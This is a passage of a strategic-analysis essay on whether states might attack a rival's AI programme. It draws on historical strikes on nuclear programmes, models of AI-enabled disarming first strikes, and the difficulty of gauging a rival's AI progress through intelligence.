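This is the closest precedent for an attack on a nuclear-armed rival's most important weapons programme. China had the bomb by then, but the CIA estimated that it had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, all of which a first strike might have destroyed. The State Department still put the chance of an attack well below 50%. Its analysts thought that the Soviet Union couldn't be sure of destroying every weapon, that China might rebuild, and that an attack could lead to a long, possibly all-out war. China's leaders had little faith in their own arsenal and tried to deter an attack mainly with the prospect of an endless conventional war against a vast population.

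The Soviet leaders' reasons for holding back are less well documented. Gerson thinks they wanted a border settlement and made threats to get one, so they may never have been close to attacking. If that was their aim, the threats worked. Beijing had ignored similar threats in the spring but agreed to talks in September, after the head of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike.

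The threats also frightened China more than Moscow probably intended. Chinese leaders began to suspect that the border talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. In October they left Beijing, and on the 18th they put their nuclear forces on full alert for the only time on record. China negotiated over the border but did not give up its nuclear programme.

### Osirak and al Kibar

Israel has twice bombed a reactor in another country without warning. In June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

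Israel's raid destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but it may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq had wanted Osirak for the know-how, not to make plutonium for weapons. Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the programme. Nobody knows how fast Iraq would have moved if Israel had left the reactor alone, so any estimate of the delay in years is guesswork.

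The attack on Syria is easier to call a success. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to do it. Bush thought that the bombing would be easy but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Few leaders condemned Israel after the raid. Syria didn't retaliate, bulldozed the remains and is not known to have started another reactor. It had lost its one essential facility and would have needed foreign help to replace it. Israel also kept quiet about the raid for years, which made it easier for Syria to pretend that little had happened.

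### Iran, from sabotage to war

Iran's programme was larger and better protected, and its enemies have had to attack it repeatedly. The first well-known attack was Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010 and most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. It made uranium centrifuges at Natanz run at damaging speeds while showing their operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at around that time. Estimates of how long the attack delayed the programme range from almost no time to about two years. Iran did not respond with force, but it repaired the plant, went on enriching uranium and invested in its own hackers, whom American prosecutors later accused of attacking US banks.

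In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists, and the United States then joined the attack. The American raid used about 75 guided weapons, including 14 of the largest bunker-busting bombs, according to Global Security Review's *How US and Israeli Attacks on Iran Will Reshape the Future*. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, accepted a ceasefire and suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for its highly enriched uranium. The Soufan Center (2025) warned that other nuclear-armed states could use the raid as a precedent to justify preventive strikes.

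On 28 February 2026, eight months after that ceasefire, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. They attacked far more than nuclear sites this time, which makes it hard to say how much the war has delayed an Iranian bomb. Iran retaliated against targets including commercial data centres in the Gulf.

The 2025 strikes on Iran were much heavier than the raid on al Kibar but delayed the nuclear program less. Iran had several sites, thousands of trained people and material that it could move. Research on 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 also found modest delays from peacetime raids and smaller ones from wartime raids, which often missed or overlooked their targets. The most effective raids came long before the target country was close to a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify because the threat is still mostly a prediction.

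### Which programmes attract attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested statistically what makes a state more likely to attack another's nuclear facilities. They collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state carried out or seriously considered such an attack, and compared these with the much larger number of cases in which neither happened. They included attacks that were only considered because actual attacks are rare.

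Attacks and plans were more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict or divergent foreign-policy interests, or if the target was highly autocratic. The estimated effect of past violence was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Other researchers reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the original data and got the same number. The plausible range runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is very likely positive, but its size is uncertain.

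An earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), also reported that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Some individual cases seem to conflict with this finding. According to Fuhrmann's own survey, fear of the military consequences helped keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and India called off an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation. One explanation may be that a state that plans an attack and then abandons it out of fear still counts as having considered one.

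If these results applied to AI, China would seem a likely target for the United States. The two countries fought each other in Korea, their interests diverge widely, and China is a one-party state. But no target in the data had nuclear weapons. The finding that attackers accepted the risk of retaliation from countries like Iraq is almost no evidence of whether they would accept it from a country that could destroy their cities.

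*Unfair fights*, a study of preventive conflict and new nuclear programmes, adds that such conflict is more likely when the attacker starts out much stronger than the target. Rising states that are approaching or overtaking their rivals, which many scholars consider the classic danger, were not especially prone to it. Most of the cases above fit this pattern. Israel and the United States were attacking weaker countries to protect an existing advantage, much like the AI leader that worried Burdette and Demelash.

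### Japan and the oil embargo

Japan in 1941 is the major exception, because it attacked a much stronger country. It also attacked because it faced running out of oil, whereas the states in the weapon-programme cases were responding to what a rival was building. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice cut off the source of about four-fifths of its oil. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years, or less if it went to war.

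The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China. Japan's leaders decided instead to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, and attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to stop it from interfering. Several of them doubted that Japan could win a long war, but they expected it to grow weaker every month they waited, so attacking in December seemed less risky than attacking a year later. Japan fits the bargaining model's description of a declining state, except that the United States had deliberately caused much of the decline.

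American restrictions on AI chips resemble the oil embargo on Japan, which is a reason for caution about tightening them suddenly. Still, China is under much less pressure than Japan was. Chips keep working for years, whereas oil is used up when it is burned. China also makes some of its own chips, and its laboratories rent or smuggle others. Japan was able to capture oil fields and pump from them, but Taiwan's chip plants depend on a constant supply of foreign machines, parts and expertise, so an invader could easily end up with plants that produced nothing. China would also have to consider the risk of nuclear retaliation, which Japan did not face when it attacked.

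The embargo was so dangerous because it gave Japan a deadline, so the comparison would become more worrying if Chinese leaders came to believe they had only a year or two before the gap in computing power became permanent.

### From reactors to data centres

The table compares the nuclear cases on two points that matter for AI.

| Target | Outcome | Did it have nuclear weapons? | Did the target have civilian uses? |
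|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | No attack | Not until August 1949 | Yes, plans were for war against the whole country |
| China, 1963–64 | Plans, no attack | No | Little |
| China, 1969 | Threats, no attack | Yes, a few | Little |
| Iraq, 1981 | Reactor bombed | No | Yes, research |
| Syria, 2007 | Reactor bombed | No | None known |
| Iran, Stuxnet | Centrifuges sabotaged | No | Yes, according to Iran |
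| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Many sites bombed | No | Yes, according to Iran |

None of the countries that suffered these attacks had nuclear weapons, with the possible exception of Israel, which was widely believed to have them when Iraq fired Scud missiles towards its Dimona reactor in 1991. Those missiles missed by a long way, and Iraq was already at war with a coalition led by the United States. The record therefore contains no successful attack on a nuclear-armed state's weapons programme, and nothing like a large raid on the United States or China. That is decent evidence that an air attack on either country's data centres is unlikely. It is weaker evidence against sabotage, since Stuxnet did not provoke a war even though Iran had good reason to be angry.

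Everyone in these cases also agreed about what the weapon was. After Hiroshima every government knew that an atomic bomb mattered, and a test left traces that other countries could detect. Even so, the Americans misread China's programme and the Israelis may have misread Iraq's. No comparable event has demonstrated the power of AGI, so even leaders who come to believe in it will have a much vaguer idea of what to attack and when.

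Civilian uses have not protected nuclear sites from attack. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor even though it was under international safeguards, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's half-built power station at Bushehr during their war in the 1980s. But the world economy did not depend on either site. A big American data centre may serve banks, hospitals and governments in dozens of countries, some of them friendly to the attacker, so hitting it would do far more damage and make more enemies than those strikes did.

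AI's civilian value also makes bargaining harder. In 1994 the United States considered attacking North Korea's nuclear sites, but instead agreed to a deal in which North Korea would freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and power reactors that were harder to misuse. The deal eventually collapsed, but it was possible because safer reactors could replace the existing ones. A similar trade for a government's best AI is much harder to imagine, because the same model might write its companies' software and plan its military operations.

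Attacks would probably also delay an AI project less than a nuclear one. Iraq and Syria each had a single building that mattered most, whereas China has dozens of strong AI developers and the American companies spread their work across many sites. A developer that lost a data centre could move a copy of its model to another. An attacker might still want a delay of a few months if it expected to reach superintelligence first in that time. But the target would probably hide and disperse its project, as Iraq did after Osirak, and its rivals would then know even less about how close it was to superintelligence.

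## Whether AI could expose and disarm a nuclear arsenal

The case for attacking a rival before it builds superintelligence depends heavily on whether the rival's AI could prevent nuclear retaliation.

A disarming strike is a counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate seriously. Strategists call a perfect one a "splendid first strike". The attacker has to find the weapons, tell them apart from decoys, follow them until its own weapons arrive, destroy them, and shoot down whatever the victim still launches. It might also disable the command network so surviving crews never receive an order to fire. There is no public evidence that any country could do all this to Russia or China today.

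### Finding and following the weapons

Silos can't move, so attackers already know where they are and AI adds little to the search. Truck-mounted missiles, which Russia and China both have, are much harder to find.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search for nuclear weapons. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can look at, and AI is already good at sorting such material. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training software to recognise them.

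Bracken (2026) goes further in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, arguing that militaries can now track mobile targets, including many missiles and submarines, by using AI to combine data from space sensors, drones and hacked phones. Bracken compares this to the phone apps of American car insurers, which can work out from driving patterns whether a parent or a teenager is driving. But drivers install those apps voluntarily to get a discount, whereas a missile crew trying to avoid detection can leave its phones behind.

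An attacker would have to locate a mobile launcher repeatedly, because it keeps moving. If it drives at 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within an area of about 11,300 square kilometres an hour after the last sighting, but only about 80 square kilometres after five minutes. More frequent sightings therefore shrink the search area. However, a long-range missile takes up to 30 minutes to arrive, and in that time the launcher could move anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres, however good the last picture was.

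The attacker must therefore keep watching and redirect its weapon in flight, fire from much closer, or, as most unclassified models assume, bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads. Pimpale (2026) notes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a submarine-launched missile on a flattened path could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. That would cut the area the truck could reach to about 310 square kilometres, or less if it had to stay on roads.

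China and Russia can cheaply make their mobile launchers harder to find by hanging netting over roads, parking launchers in tunnels and building decoy trucks. In a war they could also attack the surveillance satellites. None of this requires advanced AI. Moving at night or under cloud will help less in future, because radar satellites work in both conditions. The United States is developing a constellation of them for continuous surveillance, but the first launch isn't due until 2028.

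Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. Missing even one could be disastrous, because a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

AI might help find submarines by combining signals too faint to be useful separately, such as sonar echoes, the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and the slight surface wake a moving submarine can leave. Pimpale suggests pairing radar satellites, which can detect such wakes in some conditions, with laser satellites that could find submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Following a submarine continuously would instead take underwater drones, which currently have trouble operating on their own. All of this is at the research stage, and navies can respond with jamming and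 underwater loudspeakers that imitate submarines. Winter-Levy cites researcher Tom Stefanick's estimate that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

Submarines have been easier to find in the past, though. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. The US never came close to being able to sink them all at once, but a country can evidently be more exposed than it realises for years.

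### Hitting the weapons and intercepting the rest

Once an attacker knows where the weapons are, destroying them depends mostly on accuracy, which has improved greatly without much help from AI. Keir Lieber of Georgetown University and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College are the best-known scholars who argue that counterforce attacks have become easier. Pimpale cites their 2017 finding that modern missiles are much more precise than Cold War ones. An attacker could therefore use smaller warheads that cause little fallout, and might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. A government might be more willing to consider such an attack, but the death toll would stay that low only if no retaliation got through.

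Command networks are the most uncertain target. The American one has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and mobile command centres. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit, so finding them with AI wouldn't help an attacker much. Hacking the networks is more plausible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos has shown that AI can discover software flaws, but Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to take over an early-warning system outright, though it might confuse or delay one. Even a delay could help an attacker who needed another hour to hunt for launchers.

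A hacker would also struggle to know whether such an attack would work. Testing it on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear war, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may contain orders to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger a launch if its leadership was destroyed.

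Missiles that survive a first strike still have to get past missile defences. These have less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track possibly hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, pick out the warheads from the decoys and hit them. AI could help with tracking and with telling warheads from decoys, but it would need good data on enemy decoys, and Russia and China could deliberately make their missile tests misleading. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

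Pimpale's argument is mainly about cost. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the defending country loses the spending race. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s the country with the best AI could use it to develop and build military hardware at a tenth of the cost, and could then afford to put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The American Golden Dome programme is already pursuing interceptors in space.

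The numbers don't quite support this. A tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and reaching the $100,000 in Pimpale's example of a cheap interceptor would take a hundredfold saving. Even tenfold looks optimistic. Research and administration make up 50% to 70% of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale uses, so if AI did all of that for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from making and launching the rockets, which takes a lot of materials and physical work. Pimpale expects parts to become cheaper too, because much of their price reflects design and testing.

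The American lead in AI would also have to last for the years it would take to build a shield in space. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so unless that gap grew enormously, China would probably have similar design tools long before the shield was finished.

### Why 99% may not be enough

If an attacker has a 90% chance of tracking each of 100 mobile launchers and a 90% chance of destroying each one it tracks, it will destroy 81 on average, and 19 will survive. With a 99% chance at both steps, the average number of survivors falls to about two, but the attacker still has only about a 13% chance (0.9801^100) of destroying all 100.

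The last column of the table adds a missile defence that stops 80% of incoming warheads, assuming each surviving launcher fires one.

| Chance of success at each step | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that at least one warhead lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19 | Almost 100% | 98% |
| 99% | 2 | 87% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% | 4% |

Missile defence is therefore far more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that waits to be attacked. A system that intercepts 80% of warheads would let about 20 through in an attack of 100, but it could stop both if the enemy had only two left after a first strike. That is why Russia and China worry about American missile defences even though these couldn't stop a full attack.

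Firing more weapons at each launcher has limited benefit because the attacker can't target launchers it hasn't located. With 90% tracking, about 10 launchers escape no matter how many warheads the attacker has. AI could therefore contribute most by improving tracking.

All of this assumes that the launchers' fates are independent. Disabling the command system would break that assumption, because one success would cut off every launcher at once. Suppose the attacker has a 50% chance of cutting off all the launchers for long enough to hunt down the survivors. At 99% for both steps, the chance of any retaliation falls from 87% to about 43%, a larger drop than any plausible improvement in missile accuracy would produce.

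Shared failures can also ruin an attack. A decoy that fools the attacker's software in one valley may fool it everywhere. In the extreme case, the attacker either tracks every launcher or tracks none, and its weapons either all work or all fail. If tracking and weapons each have a 90% chance of working, the attacker has an 81% chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 19% chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is still 19, but a reckless leader might accept this gamble and would reject the one with independent failures.

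China's arsenal is easier to attack in peacetime than these figures suggest, because China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles. If only 34 launchers had warheads, an attacker with a 99% chance of success at each step would have about an even chance of destroying them all. It would also have to destroy the stored warheads before crews could fetch them. In a crisis China could arm and disperse many more missiles, so an attacker would do best to strike before the crisis was obvious.

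### The dispute over what AI can change

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang suggest that a race to superintelligence could create temporary opportunities for a disarming strike. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), Lonergan treats this idea as an example of the hype about military AI common in the technology industry.

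Lieber and Press reached a similar conclusion about deterrence without assuming superintelligence. They warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending and, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, renewed the warning 17 years later. Nobody has tested their conclusion, and China has more than doubled its arsenal since 2019, the kind of response that makes such warnings less likely to come true.

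Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", told 80,000 Hours that AI probably won't destroy second-strike capability, because states will respond to each improvement in detection with new ways to hide. But they also think an arsenal could become dangerously exposed for a time if AI improves faster than states can adapt. An intelligence explosion or a slow bureaucracy would make this more likely.

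James Fearon is more sceptical. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his essay for Perry World House and RAND, he argues that AGI could cancel the effects of nuclear weapons only by making a disarming strike reliable or providing a nearly perfect defence. He thinks neither is likely, even with superintelligence.

He mainly objects that a disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain actions to succeed at the same time, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. AI could run simulations, but these would rest on guesses about equipment, weather and what the enemy might do. Arithmetic supports his objection. An attacker facing 100 launchers would need a success rate of about 99.97% at both steps to bring the chance of any launcher surviving below 6.5%, the most nuclear risk that the declining state in the earlier worked example would accept. To be reasonably sure that a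 weapon fails less than 0.03% of the time, testers would need about 10,000 trials in a row without a failure.

Fearon also lists what a threatened country could do:

- **Against tracking:** build more decoys, keep bombers in the air, and perhaps hide weapons on the seabed or in distant orbits.
- **Against hacking:** cut nuclear systems off from outside networks much more strictly, and use printed code tables for messages that have to travel by radio.
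- **Against missile defence:** use hypersonic missiles, which can change course unpredictably, or deliver bombs by some other route. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities.

Some writers assume that superintelligence could overcome all of these obstacles. Fearon replies that if one may imagine any ability that physics allows, there is nothing left to discuss. He accepts that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he thinks nuclear war might not be among the worst problems in that case. The RAND analyst Edward Geist goes further than Fearon and argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

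Fearon is probably right about a planned attack on a well-hidden arsenal, but his argument is weaker on timing. New submarines take years to build, and he accepts that AI could make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed. Several of his countermeasures would also be very dangerous, including one in which nuclear powers preserve deterrence by hiding bombs in each other's ports.

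Strategists also disagree about how much a partly successful strike would matter, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours. Most academic theorists think that destroying even 90% of an enemy's arsenal would achieve little, since the rest could still cause a catastrophe. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If leaders accept that, AI could change what they are willing to risk even without making a splendid first strike possible.

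### What Chinese military researchers fear

In the *New York Times* of 23 November 2026, Chris Buckley, the paper's chief China correspondent, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese military and civilian studies. Stanciuc reports that Chinese researchers fear AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the time American nuclear decisions take from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

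A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour would cover 15 to 30 kilometres in the old decision time, but only 1.5 kilometres in 90 seconds. That would make it much easier to hit, although the attacking missile would still need time to arrive. Two Chinese researchers forecast the 90-second figure, and there is no sign that the United States has such a system. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, told the *Times* that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape everything leaders rely on to decide whether to launch.

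Chinese researchers are also studying how AI could help China's missiles get past American defences, according to *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (Noude, 2026). Xi Jinping chaired a meeting on military uses of AI in July. An American commission says China's military is trying to get Nvidia's most advanced chips. The *Times* also suggested that fear of American AI could make China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal.

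The review is good evidence that people close to China's nuclear forces are thinking hard about this problem, but much weaker evidence of what Xi believes. It contains no official Chinese statement, and any collection of studies on AI and nuclear weapons will include many authors who think the subject is important. Military researchers everywhere also have reasons to stress foreign threats. The studies also don't show that American AI can find the missiles now.

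In a November 2025 white paper, China's government promised to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires and never to use them first (Liang, 2026). According to American intelligence, China has meanwhile put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. This could still be consistent with the promise, because the minimum China needs rises if its leaders expect fewer missiles to survive an attack.

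AI makes an existing worry worse, but it can't be the main reason for the build-up. The Jamestown Foundation quotes a scholar at China's National Defense University who already warned in 2018 that precise conventional weapons could threaten nuclear forces. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that since the 1960s the size and shape of the arsenal have followed leaders' views of who the main adversary is. The old force was meant for the Soviet Union, and the United States is a much harder opponent.

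### How fear alone could lead to an attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, and the burglar would rather leave. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It can cause a preemptive attack even if neither side has anything to gain from war.

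The survival figures show how AI could make this fear more dangerous. Suppose a government wants only to limit the damage to its own country, and suspects that a rival with 100 launchers is about to strike. If it waits and the rival strikes, it suffers 100 units of damage. If it strikes first with 90% success at both steps, 19 launchers survive and it suffers 19 units. It therefore expects less damage from striking first if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 19%. With 99% success at both steps, a 2% chance is enough. If a first strike could destroy only a tenth of the launchers, the government would have to be more than 90% sure that the rival would attack.

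AI could therefore create a strong incentive to attack long before it made a disarming strike reliable. The calculation leaves out a great deal, including the millions of foreigners the attack would kill and the chance that waiting would reveal a false alarm. A leader who considered losing 19 cities just as unacceptable as losing 100 wouldn't reason this way. But a leader who believed in damage limitation might, and a rival who knew this would have good reason to fear an attack.

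The fear differs between the United States and China. China couldn't save its cities by striking first, because it has no prospect of destroying the much larger American arsenal, but it would still have a reason to fire its missiles before it lost them. Its preparations would look very much like preparations for an attack, and the American suspicions they raised would give China more reason to prepare.

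Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a first strike in peacetime just because AI has improved the odds. He thinks the more likely danger is reciprocal fear during an intense crisis or early in a war. Karl Mueller, writing in the same Perry World House and RAND volume, adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so even if a disarming strike were impossible, fear that a rival was about to achieve one could motivate an attack.

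A frightened government would probably try to protect its arsenal before it considered using it. Dispersing launchers would make them harder to hit, but it would also put more nuclear weapons on the roads, where accidents and theft are more likely. Commanders cut off from the capital might need authority to launch on their own. If a government waited until a crisis to disperse its forces, its rival could easily mistake the move for preparation to attack.

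Launch on warning, or firing missiles as soon as sensors detect an attack, protects missiles in silos because they leave before the enemy's warheads arrive. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that China's new sensors and command chain are better evidence of how its doctrine is changing than its growing number of warheads. But if a submarine-launched missile arrives in 10 minutes, a government has less than that to detect it, decide whether the warning is real and launch its own missiles. Interference with the warning system would make that decision even harder. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a group of American and Chinese experts warned that AI interference with a nuclear command network could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

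Building more missiles is slower but gives leaders more time in a crisis. If an attacker succeeded 99% of the time at each step, the chance that at least one launcher survived would rise from 87% with 100 launchers to 98% with 200. The United States might then build more interceptors and more weapons to cover the extra targets, and China would again feel exposed.

China also can't be sure how much protection it needs. It would notice thousands of new interceptors in orbit, and would have years to respond while the United States built them. But if the United States got better at finding launchers in images it already collects, China might not see any sign of it. Winter-Levy thinks such progress could open a larger window of vulnerability. China could also fear progress that hadn't happened, because it would have no easy way to rule it out.

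## How a rival would know that a breakthrough was near

Fear of a rival's AI gives a government reason to attack only when it thinks the decisive moment is close, and it would rely on its intelligence services to judge that. Those services can track the buildings, chips and people behind an AI project fairly well, but they have much more trouble tracking the research, which has lately mattered more.

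### What outsiders can observe

Data centres are the easiest thing to watch. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a developer can't easily put them underground. Satellites can photograph the construction and detect the waste heat. Analysts can use the cooling equipment and grid connection to estimate how much power a site could draw, and so roughly how many chips it could hold. They can't tell from any of this whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

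Chip purchases also leave traces, because few companies make the best chips and governments watch exports. But smuggled and rented chips make the count unreliable, and a large order can have an innocent purpose. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

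An intelligence service can also see whom a laboratory hires and who has stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission. He inferred that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. A similar halt in publication would be much weaker evidence today, since AI companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

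Released models are the best public evidence of how good a rival's AI is, and Chinese companies let anyone download many of theirs. But a government that relied on released models would learn of an acceleration in progress long after it began. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the group's index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. A single model could also catch such a government off guard. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after spending much less than American developers did on frontier models, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

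A rival could learn things from stolen documents or a source inside the laboratory that it couldn't learn from satellites. Arnold thinks this is easier for China than for the United States, because security at American laboratories is lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state that can watch its citizens with few restrictions.

### What stays inside the laboratory

Outsiders can't normally see a laboratory's new algorithms, its unreleased models, or how much its AI is speeding up its research. In an unusual disclosure on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributed most of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the individual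 calculations used to measure the size of a training run. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one commenter noted that Anthropic's largest models could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The commenter also halved an estimate of the hardware behind another group of Claude models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000.

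Kaplan's charts also included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An intelligence service that judged Anthropic only by its public products would have underestimated the company.

Public tests reveal even less about how much AI is speeding up AI research, as Anthropic acknowledged in an essay reposted by 53AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with deep access to Anthropic and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. But METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of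 that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain.

Analysts who read the public version disagree about the cause of the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, arguing that Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, agrees with METR. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must be making researchers about ten times faster to double overall progress, because experiments still need computing power and the easy ideas run out. If the acceleration compounded, the simplest extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. A foreign analyst would have to choose between these explanations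 with far less evidence than METR had.

Even a spy who stole a lab's training charts might misjudge how capable its models are. Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks by trial and error and can gain a lot of ability that the loss doesn't reflect. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

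A rival could just as easily see a breakthrough that isn't happening. METR estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but measures of what the models can do have not accelerated to match. Researchers disagree about why. A foreign intelligence service that had only the loss curve might well have concluded that an intelligence explosion was under way.

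### Judging a rival by its data centres

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might get 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 chips for 90 days, and they would draw roughly 45 megawatts with cooling. Many ordinary cloud data centres use that much. A run a tenth of the size would need only about 3,200 chips. Anthropic now wants regulation to start at that smaller size because a 10²⁶ threshold could miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

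The size of a rival's biggest data centre is a poor guide to how close that rival is to a breakthrough. American analysts reassured by their country's sevenfold lead in computing capacity could miss an efficient Chinese project, while Chinese analysts could see American companies building enormous data centres to serve paying customers and wrongly conclude that they were rushing to build superintelligence.

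Data centres still matter because laboratories need chips to test ideas as well as to do the final training run. In the model that Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times computing power to the power of 0.45. Ten times as much computing power with the same labour would make progress nearly three times as fast.

Many new algorithms also bring large gains only in large training runs. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A country with few chips would find such techniques harder to discover and would gain less from stealing them. Counting chips is therefore better for ruling out a breakthrough than for predicting one, though better algorithms keep lowering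 the number of chips a country needs.

### Five false alarms in six

Suppose a rival is near a decisive breakthrough in 2% of years. Warning signs appear in 90% of those years, but also in 10% of other years, perhaps because the rival is building data centres for ordinary business. Over 1,000 years, the rival would be near a breakthrough in 20, and warning signs would appear in 18 of them. They would also appear in 98 of the other 980 years. Only 18 of the 116 warnings, or about 16%, would be correct.

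These signs are probably better than any an outside observer has now, but most of the alarms are still false because breakthroughs are rare.

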